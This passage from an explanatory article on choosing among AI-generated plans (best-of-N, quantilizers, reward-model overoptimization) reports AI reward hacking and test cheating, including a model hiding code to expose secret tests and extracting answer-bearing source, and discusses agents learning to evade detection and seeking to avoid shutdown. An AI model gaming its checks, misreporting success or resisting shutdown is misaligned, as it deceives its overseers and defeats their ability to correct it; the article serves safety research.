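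Other papers suggest that training can add new abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training does promote correct reasoning when the reasoning is measured as well as the final answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a search agent. On questions that needed two searches in sequence, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, and the original model solved 77. That is a small difference from one 7-billion-parameter model, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

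Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training struggles to add solutions. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives an *advantage*,

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where *r* is its reward, r̄ the group's average, σ the standard deviation within the group and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Cai and colleagues therefore gave their models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed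 it by −0.5. New abilities gained this way come partly from the teacher that wrote the solutions, so a record of careful administrators would no longer be good evidence about what the generator proposes.

These experiments used fairly small models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. But the file-server company has reason to worry whether or not training creates new proposals. Even if training only changes how often existing proposals appear, it can make a plan that appears once in 10,000 draws common. Wu and colleagues report a graph-colouring task on which training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although the base model could already solve every problem given enough attempts. When training narrows the range of proposals, it removes harmful plans that score badly but makes harmful plans that score well more common.

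The advantage formula also implies that this is most likely on tasks where ordinary plans usually fail, because a loophole gains most there. Suppose the file-server agent drafts eight plans per training task and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise. With the harder five-terabyte target, seven ordinary plans might fail while the one that deletes the backups succeeds. That plan's advantage would be about 2.6, and each of the others would get about −0.4. If all eight plans had reached an easier target, every advantage would be zero and training would not favour the deletion. If one draw in 10,000 is harmful and the agent drafts eight plans per task, the first harmful plan would appear after about 1,250 tasks on average, which isn't many for a training run.

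### Cheating by trained models

Recent evaluations have caught language models using loopholes far too often for these cases to be rare accidents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that in its own documentation OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating.

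The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. On several of the long tasks, every run involved a detected attempt to cheat, so METR had no data left for those tasks when it discarded the runs with cheating. That fits the idea that loopholes displace other plans where honest success is hardest.

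In a November 2025 background note, the US standards institute NIST collected similar cases. Users of a programming test found agents searching a project's history for its future fixes. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that no model could pass without cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. NIST connects the problem to reinforcement learning, which can reward unintended solutions during training if developers design the tasks carelessly.

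These reports don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because none of them compares the same model before and after it. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how often a model cheats. An agent in such a test also works through many steps and sees the result of each, so its cheating rate isn't the rate at which a generator proposes a bad plan in a single draw. But the cases are strong evidence about finished generators, and they make it unreasonable to assume that loophole plans turn up only once in 10,000 draws on every kind of task, particularly a task that has no honest solution. If the file-server agent had an acceptable way to report that it can't free five terabytes, deleting something important would at least not be its only way to finish.

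METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would be more concerned about a later model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The file-server company would face the same uncertainty if it penalised every training run in which somebody noticed missing backups. The generator might stop deleting backups, or it might propose more plans whose damage takes longer to notice.

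## Deciding how many candidates to compare

A generator that proposes deleting the backups once in 10,000 draws becomes more dangerous as the agent draws more plans from it, and best-of-N puts a precise limit on how much more. The agent can carry out a harmful plan only if at least one of its N candidates is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability *q*, then

P(the agent carries out a harmful plan) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ N · q.

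The first step holds for any evaluator, however bad. The second holds because the chance that at least one of N things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The argument doesn't depend on what "harmful" means, so best-of-N can't make any set of plans, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of, more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

If harmful plans always score highest, the agent carries one out exactly as often as the first limit allows, which is in 0.03% of tasks at N = 3, 0.16% at N = 16 and 9.5% at N = 1,000. If the evaluator scored harmful plans no differently from ordinary ones, the rate would stay at 0.01% for every N.

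The limit of N · q doesn't need the draws to be independent, but each draw must have the same chance of being harmful, which isn't true when the agent revises its drafts to raise their scores. The limit also applies to only one choice. Suppose an agent compares three candidates at each of 20 steps. If one bad command does the harm, the total risk is still at most 60 times the rate per draw. The risk can grow much faster if the harm comes from a particular series of ordinary commands, because the evaluator can favour every one of them, making that series up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely.

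### What the divergence measures

Researchers often describe best-of-N by its KL divergence from the base distribution instead of by N. To calculate it, rank all possible plans by proxy score, and let *v* be the share of draws that score below a given plan. For a single draw, *v* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below *v* only if all N do, which has probability vᴺ, so its density is N · vᴺ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-N changes a plan's probability. At the very top of the ranking it equals N, which is the earlier limit again. Averaging its logarithm over the plans the agent selects gives

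KL = ∫₀¹ N vᴺ⁻¹ ln(N vᴺ⁻¹) dv = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 0.43 nats for three candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. It assumes that no single plan has an appreciable probability. Otherwise it gives only an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter ones. For example, if a generator can produce only two different plans, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the agent compares.

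The divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so it is a poor guide to how often the agent will choose any one rare plan. An agent using best-of-1,000 deletes the backups in at most 9.5% of tasks. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could diverge from the base distribution by the same 5.91 nats and delete them in about 70% of tasks, if all of its divergence went into that one plan. A designer who uses best-of-N should therefore reason from N, which limits the probability of each plan separately.

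### Where true quality turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured how much good the extra candidates do, which the limit on harm doesn't determine. Because human judgements are expensive, a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those labels. A language model then wrote N answers to each prompt, a proxy chose one, and the gold model graded the choice.

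One prompt asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner among ten answers was "A sponge". Among 100 answers, the proxy preferred a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored that answer 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold model scored it −0.34, against 0.48. Among 30,000 answers the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge. Single questions are erratic like this, but averaged over many prompts the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. It followed the curve

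gain in gold score = d (a − b · d), where d = √KL,

and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores held up better. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, with selection favouring answers unlike any the proxy had learned from.

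The gain peaks at d = a/2b, and the curve is flat near the peak. Half that distance, d = a/4b, gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. If the peak is at four nats, or about 150 candidates, then six candidates would give roughly three-quarters of the maximum gain and lower the limit on harm for the file server from 1.5% to 0.06%. This is a good practical reason to stop well short of the peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates. They wanted to know how far one can safely select, given the number of comparisons M that the evaluator learned from. In their model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

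σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Selecting harder helps only until K reaches the second term. After that, the evaluator has no more information to offer.

In the experiments M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain grew in line with √(ln M). That formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth is very slow either way. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), the 500-fold increase in data from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with ln(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, N can grow at most roughly in proportion to the evaluator's training data. However, their model has no equivalent of backup plans and describes only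 average quality.

### The same curve for the file server

Suppose the true value of an ordinary clean-up rises steadily with its place in the evaluator's ranking, from 40 points at the bottom to 70 near the top. Suppose also that the top-ranked 0.01% of draws delete the only backups and each have a true value of −1,000.

| Candidates | Divergence (nats) | Chance of deleting the backups | Average true value |
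|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 54.9 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.03% | 62.2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 66.5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 59.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | −31.9 |

The average is highest at 16 candidates, where one clean-up in 625 destroys the backups. In the average, slightly better results from the other clean-ups outweigh that loss, but the company may not agree that they make up for it. Tests can also easily miss the peak. In 500 trial clean-ups with 16 candidates each, there is a 45% chance that the agent never deletes any backups, and the measured average would then seem to keep rising with the number of candidates.

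Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-N the average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The result helps a designer, because once quality has risen and begun to fall, it won't recover at some larger N. If r(v) is the average true quality of plans at position *v* in the ranking, the turning point is where the average stops changing with N:

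∫₀¹ r(v) · (1 + N ln v) · vᴺ⁻¹ dv = 0.

The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. People or a slower, better evaluator must supply the true scores once. In one test, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a softened rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gave an average true reward 10% higher than best-of-N when tuned in the same way. When a proxy consistently conflicts with true quality, the best setting is not to select at all.

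### Coverage and pessimism

A generator that often writes good plans needs fewer draws to produce one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this through *coverage*. Take an ideal agent π\* and average, over the plans it would choose, how many times likelier it makes each plan than the generator does:

C = average of π\*(p) / β(p), for plans *p* drawn from π\*.

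If one draw in 50 is an excellent clean-up, and the ideal agent chooses only those, in the generator's own proportions, then C = 50. Let R be the range of true values and ε the evaluator's typical error, meaning the square root of its mean squared error over the generator's ordinary output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal agent by at most about

R · C / N + ε · √N.

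As N grows, the first term shrinks because the agent is more likely to draw an excellent plan, and the second grows because the agent selects for the evaluator's errors. Selection makes no plan more than N times as likely, as noted at the start of this section, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on selected plans is at most √N times the typical error. Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows with (R · C / ε)^(2/3). The agent should therefore compare more candidates when the evaluator is more accurate or the generator rarely writes excellent plans.

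Rare, huge errors can dominate ε. The file-server evaluator overrates the backups plan by 1,096 points, which adds 1,096²/10,000, or about 120, to the mean squared error. If it is off by five points on every other plan, those plans together add only 25. The typical error is then about 12 points, but a trial with a few hundred plans would probably miss the backups plan and give an estimate of five points.

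Huang and colleagues also propose a *pessimistic* alternative, which separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It aims to choose each plan with its base probability multiplied by a weight of

max{0, (score − λ) / b},

where *b* sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average one. Since scores have a maximum, so does the weight. Extra draws help the agent follow this distribution more accurately, but they don't make it select any harder. A harmful plan can therefore become only a fixed number of times likelier, even if the agent draws 10,000 plans.

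The two rules were compared on language-model answers to school mathematics problems (the GSM8K test), with four evaluators and a budget of 8,192 draws. The table shows the change in accuracy for the small model Phi-3-Mini relative to a single answer.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
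| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest evaluator, choosing among thousands of answers was worse than taking the first one. With the two largest evaluators, best-of-N still did well at 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic rule made no clear difference. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned its caution but didn't tune N. Still, these results rule out a universal safe number of candidates, because the same N helped with some evaluators and hurt with others.

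*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. It also reports that the accuracy of a pessimistic variant keeps improving as N grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win-rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison. They find that best-of-N can still exploit the evaluator's errors, and propose a variant that provably prevents this. Win-rate suits chat answers, but it would be a poor measure for the file server, because deleting the backups and a slightly slow clean-up would each count as one lost comparison.

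### When the evaluator makes enormous errors

Rare, enormous errors can also make a small divergence misleading. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity Q is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so that eᵗˣ · P(Q > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. If proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence.

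The proof works by shifting a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose one draw in *t*² scores above *t*, for every large *t*. A million-point plan then turns up once in 10¹² draws. If an agent carries out such a plan once in 10,000 tasks and otherwise behaves exactly like the generator, its average score rises by about 100 points, but its divergence from the generator is only about 0.002 nats. The true value of its work hardly changes, because it behaves as before in the other 9,999 tasks. A small divergence is therefore not evidence that a high average score reflects good work.

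Best-of-N can't make that jump unless N is enormous, because the agent in the example makes million-point plans 100 million times as likely. Heavy-tailed errors also undermine more ordinary selection. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts any plan scoring above some threshold, which is roughly what best-of-N does when N is large. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted plans falls back to the average for unselected plans. This happens because an extreme score is much more likely to come from a mediocre plan with a huge error than from a superb plan with a small one. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, selection keeps finding better plans, provided better plans exist.

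The file-server example is worse than the catastrophic case Kwa and colleagues describe, in which the agent ends up no better than the generator. In their case the errors are unrelated to a plan's true value, whereas the file-server evaluator makes its largest error on the worst plan. They note that a bounded score prevents their kind of failure, but it wouldn't help the company, because the backups plan scores only 96 and needs only to beat a sensible plan that scores 72.

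They also tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for texts that would exploit this model found no efficient ones. Using the best one in 1% of cases would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about evaluators of that period. The researchers expect light-tailed scores to mean light-tailed errors in most cases, but the file-server evaluator is an exception, since nobody could tell from its scores alone that one plan scoring 96 is really worth −1,000.

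### When more candidates are safer

The limit of N · q describes an evaluator that prefers harmful plans. If the evaluator always ranks harmful plans last, extra candidates make the agent safer, because it carries out a harmful plan only when all N candidates are harmful. The chance of that is qᴺ.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities with a robot-control model on 60 simulated tasks, ten runs each. The robot had to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as a ban on touching a person's hand. At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored each for progress and safety. The researchers then distorted the simulator in three ways, one of which made the simulated arm respond too strongly.

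| | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, distorted simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

With an accurate evaluator, comparing 75 candidates more than halved the violation rate. Even the distorted simulators did slightly more good than harm on average, but results varied between tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. In a banana-placing task, they rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the problem clearly, and the banana figures come from only ten runs per setting.

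They also looked at why unsafe movements are chosen. Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation but the score for progress outweighed it, which a designer can fix by giving safety more weight. In other cases the simulator predicted no violation. To count these cases, the researchers took saved decisions, discarded every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they considered only the first five movements, and in 161 when they considered all 75. No filter based on the same simulator could have caught these mistakes. However, 15 times as many candidates led to only 1.7 times as many of them, far below the theoretical limit.

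Most evaluators will recognise some harmful plans and overrate others. Suppose the generator is much worse than in the main example, so that one draw in ten is harmful, and the evaluator ranks one in 1,000 of those harmful plans first and the rest last. The agent then does harm if it draws an overrated plan or if all of its candidates are harmful.

| Candidates | Harm with a perfect evaluator | Harm if it overrates 1 harmful plan in 1,000 |
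|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 0.10% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% |

With the flawed evaluator, considering four candidates is about 200 times safer than considering one and 20 times safer than considering 100. The first few draws provide something harmless to choose, and further draws mostly add chances for the evaluator to make its rare mistake. It can therefore be right to consider only a few candidates, but it is reckless to consider just one.

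### Setting the number

A designer can now choose N based on the risk the company will tolerate, the rate of harmful plans and how true quality changes with N.

1. Decide on a tolerated risk per task, such as the 0.001% that keeps the chance of a loss over 1,000 clean-ups to about 1%.
2. Estimate *q*, the chance that one draw is a harmful plan which the evaluator might prefer. Use a cautious upper estimate from testing, because a rate that is ten times too low permits ten times too many candidates.
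3. Divide the tolerated risk by *q*. The result is the largest N allowed, and it has to count every plan the agent drafts, including those it discards before the final comparison.
4. Measure true quality for different values of N, and choose the smallest allowed N that gives most of the available improvement.

For the fourth step, the company doesn't need a new trial for every N. It can draw a pool of *m* plans for each test task, have administrators judge them all, and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If the agent had drawn only N plans from that pool, the plan in position *i* would have won with probability

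(i − 1 choose N − 1) / (m choose N),

because the other N − 1 plans must all come from the i − 1 plans below it. Averaging the true values with these weights gives the whole curve from one pool. It won't reveal a harmful plan that never appeared in the pool, which is why *q* needs its own, much larger test.

With the main example's numbers, the third step gives 0.001% divided by 0.01%, or a tenth of a candidate. Even a single draw is ten times too risky, so the company has to improve the generator or add a safeguard. The independent check considered earlier, which rejects 99% of harmful plans, would cut *q* to one in a million and allow ten candidates. On the earlier assumptions about ordinary clean-ups, true quality would then peak at about 166 candidates, but ten would deliver more than 80% of the improvement from a single draw to that peak.

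## Choosing at random among the better candidates

Best-of-N always carries out the highest-scoring plan, even if that plan ranks first only because the evaluator badly misjudged it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that instead picks at random from the better plans, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The score steers the agent towards good results, and drawing plans from a base distribution of things people might do keeps its methods fairly ordinary.

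### The rule and its guarantee

Let β(p) be the probability that the generator produces plan *p*, and let *q* now be a fraction that the designer chooses, such as 1%. The chance that one draw is harmful will be *h*. The agent ranks all plans by proxy score and goes down the list until the plans it has passed have a combined base probability of *q*. It then picks one of those plans with probability

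Q(p) = β(p) / q,

and never picks any other. If a plan straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability that is left over, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out. At *q* = 1 the agent simply copies the generator. As *q* approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring plan that the generator can produce.

Taylor's main result limits the damage from anything the evaluator overlooks. Let c(p) be the hidden cost of a plan, and assume it is never negative. No plan's probability exceeds β(p)/q, so

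Σ Q(p) · c(p) ≤ Σ (β(p) / q) · c(p) = (1/q) · Σ β(p) · c(p).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the generator's, even if nobody knows the costs. If a harmful plan has a cost of 1 and any other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the chance of harm, so the same limit applies to it. With *h* at one in 10,000 and *q* = 0.01, the file-server agent deletes the backups in at most 1% of tasks. It reaches that limit because the plans that delete the backups all score in the top 1%.

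A quantilizer also achieves the highest average score possible under a guaranteed limit on expected hidden cost. Suppose the designer knows only that the generator's average hidden cost is at most *k*, and wants to guarantee an expected cost of at most *k*/*q*. If a rule for choosing plans multiplies one plan's probability by *t*, all the hidden cost might belong to that plan, and the rule's expected cost would then be *t* · *k*. The designer must therefore keep every plan's probability within 1/*q* times its base probability. Within that limit, raising the probabilities of the top-scoring plans as far as allowed and dropping the rest gives the highest average score, and this is what a quantilizer does.

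So no other rule has a higher expected score for the same worst-case loss. Real losses may be distributed much more favourably than in the worst case, but the result still counts against some common alternatives. Carey points out that many methods maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, and so choose a single best action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's joint, any single action has a base probability of zero, and the possible loss has no limit.

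### A thousand clean-ups

A 1% risk might be acceptable once, but not if the agent takes it on every clean-up. The table uses the earlier assumptions about ordinary clean-ups, whose true value rises from 40 to 70 points with their place in the ranking.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of deleting backups, one task | At least once in 1,000 tasks | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 54.9 |
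| 0.1 | 0.1% | 63% | 67.4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | over 99.99% | 59.2 |
| 0.001 | 10% | practically certain | −37.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | certain | −1,000 |

Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky for this reason. The designer can adjust a setting that seems to improve performance as it raises the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". The average proxy score keeps rising down the table, so a designer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop adjusting the setting.

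Repeated choices can also combine to do harm. Suppose one draw in 100 moves the backups into the scratch folder, and one draw in 100 on the following night empties that folder. The generator does both once in 10,000 pairs of nights. If each plan scores highest on its own night, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does both every time, which is 1/*q*² times as often. MIRI's post lists repeated games among the situations where Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

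The designer could restore the guarantee by treating all 1,000 clean-ups as one long plan and quantilizing once, but this would lose most of the benefit. If scores vary independently from task to task with standard deviation *s*, choosing from the top 1% on each task raises the average score by about 2.7*s*. Choosing from the top 1% of whole series raises it by less than 0.1*s*, because high and low scores within a series mostly cancel out.

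### Sampling, and how it compares with best-of-N

An agent can't rank every possible plan, but it can approximate the rule by drawing *m* plans, keeping the *qm* with the highest scores and picking one of those with equal probability. It doesn't have to weight them, since plans the generator is more likely to produce already appear more often in the sample.

Sampling doesn't weaken the limit on harm. On average, *mh* of the *m* drafts are harmful. At worst they all reach the shortlist of *qm*, so the chance of picking one is at most *mh*/*qm* = *h*/*q*. Under best-of-N, every extra draft adds to the possible risk, but *m* cancels out here, so a quantilizer can draft more plans without raising the limit if *q* stays the same.

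With 100 drafts and *q* = 0.01, the shortlist contains a single plan, so the rule is the same as best-of-100. Best-of-N is the crudest version of a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N and gives nearly the same worst-case protection. Both delete the backups in about 1% of tasks. The agent that picked at random from the top three of 3,000 drafts was also a quantilizer, with *q* = 0.001, which is why its random pick gave so little protection.

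The two rules differ in which ordinary plans they choose. In 37% of tasks, none of the 100 draws is in the generator's top 1%, so best-of-100 chooses a lower-ranked plan, while an exact quantilizer always chooses from that 1%. With the independent check in place and the same tolerated risk as before, the company can use best-of-10 or a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. On the earlier assumptions, best-of-10 averages 67.3 points. Picking one of the top ten out of 100 drafts averages slightly more, 68.4, but requires ten times as much drafting.

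### Corrupted rewards

Random choice can protect an agent from a faulty reward signal even when it has no human behaviour to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, making the sensor give its highest possible reading. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, and the two differ in *corrupt* states. They measure an agent's *regret*, how much less true reward it earns per step than an agent that knew all the facts.

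If any state may be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well, because every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most *b* of the *n* states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common, meaning that for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

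Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/*n*, close to the worst possible. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can have the same regret. It has no way to learn which states are corrupt, so it typically ends up preferring one particular value of the observed reward, and the state that gives that value may be the shower.

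Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)*n* states qualify, of which at most *b* are corrupt, so its long-run regret is at most

1 − δ · (1 − b / ((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(b/n), which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √(b/n))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the maximizer.

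Random choice therefore beats maximizing when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and a maximizer would go to the corrupt ones. If states were corrupted at random, randomizing would not help. The agent also has to randomize over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally tries a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, whereas an agent that picks at random between the two states ends up in the good one half the time. Likewise, if the file-server generator can word the backup deletion in 1,000 ways, a shortlist of 1,000 different scripts may offer only one outcome.

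The result doesn't apply well to the backups themselves. The agent visits every state at least once before it chooses, including the corrupt ones, and the proof assumes that it can always leave them. Deleting the only backups can't be undone, so no company would let an agent try it to find out the reward. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that can't stay in one state, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

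### Hidden gains as well as hidden costs

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the evaluator overlooks only harms. Suppose it also overlooks a benefit: one draw in 100 includes a slow test of the backups that is worth 1,000 points, and one in 100 corrupts files and loses 1,000 points. The two cancel across the generator's draws, so the average hidden effect is zero. But the evaluator gives faster plans higher scores, and the top tenth of the ranking contains all the plans that corrupt files and none that test the backups. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then loses 100 points per task on average, even though the guarantee's limit, 1/*q* times the generator's average, is zero.

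Carey worked out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions, given a limit on the average hidden loss in the demonstrations.

| What the evaluator may overlook | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited losses, limited gains | Quantilizer |
| Limited losses, unlimited gains | Taking the top-scoring plan or copying the demonstrations, depending on the limits |
| Unlimited losses and gains | Copying the demonstrations |

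The file server fits the first row because a clean-up can't achieve much more than tidy disks but can do great damage. An agent doing medical research fits less well, because the evaluator might overlook an enormous benefit as easily as an enormous harm. Any departure from the demonstrations could then reduce the benefits that had been making up for the harms.

Carey also ran three experiments with simple games and human demonstrations. In *Mountain Car* the agent was supposed to drive to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In *Hopper* a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In *Video Pinball* the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of the demonstrations.

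In all three games, the agent that maximized the proxy scored well on it but badly on the real task, where the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in *Hopper*, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only in *Video Pinball*, one of those two games, so whether it applied was a poor indicator of whether the method would help. These are small tests, and the trained networks only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

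### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Nobody has to inspect each apple, which makes the method attractive, but someone has to know that the heap is mostly sound. They ask where such trusted distributions come from, and how a designer would estimate the expected error or settle on an acceptable risk.

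A model trained on administrators' behaviour is the obvious choice of base distribution, but it may occasionally do things administrators never do, and the quantilizer multiplies that error by 1/*q*. A base distribution can also be too narrow to be useful. If the model predicts with near certainty that an administrator would delete the temporary files, nearly all the drafts are the same and the quantilizer has little to choose between.

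Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that quantilization would *tile*, meaning that a quantilizer that built another agent would make it a quantilizer too. MIRI's post gives a more hopeful argument, that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection therefore also depends on the base distribution, and quantilizing can make the handover up to 1/*q* times as likely as it is under that distribution.

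Small acts with large later effects are harder to deal with. Renaming one folder might break a payroll script that runs once a year. If a clean-up has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of ten million points, the generator's expected hidden cost is ten points, and with *q* = 0.01 the quantilizer's could be as high as 1,000 under the guarantee. The usual reply is that such accidents have little to do with the proxy score, so the quantilizer would cause them about as often as the generator does. This is plausible for accidents that nobody could foresee, but less plausible if the shortcuts that make a plan fast also make it fragile. Taylor suggests what she calls targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. For the company, that domain might be the survival of files, but the company would still have to define it.

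### Seeking power without maximizing

Another worry is that an agent might gather resources or avoid being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal. MIRI's post suggests that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if such behaviour is very unusual in its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency doesn't depend on maximizing.

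They illustrate it with the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player can be caught by a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these three endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. Their theorem generalizes this count. An agent is *retargetable* if, whenever its settings make it prefer outcomes A, swapping values around gives *n* other settings that make it prefer outcomes B, with no setting counted twice. Among all the rearranged settings, at least *n* times as many then make the agent prefer B as make it prefer A. Surviving leaves more endings open than dying does, so most settings make a retargetable agent prefer to survive. Even an agent that picks an ending at random meets the condition, but one that always goes to the ghost does not.

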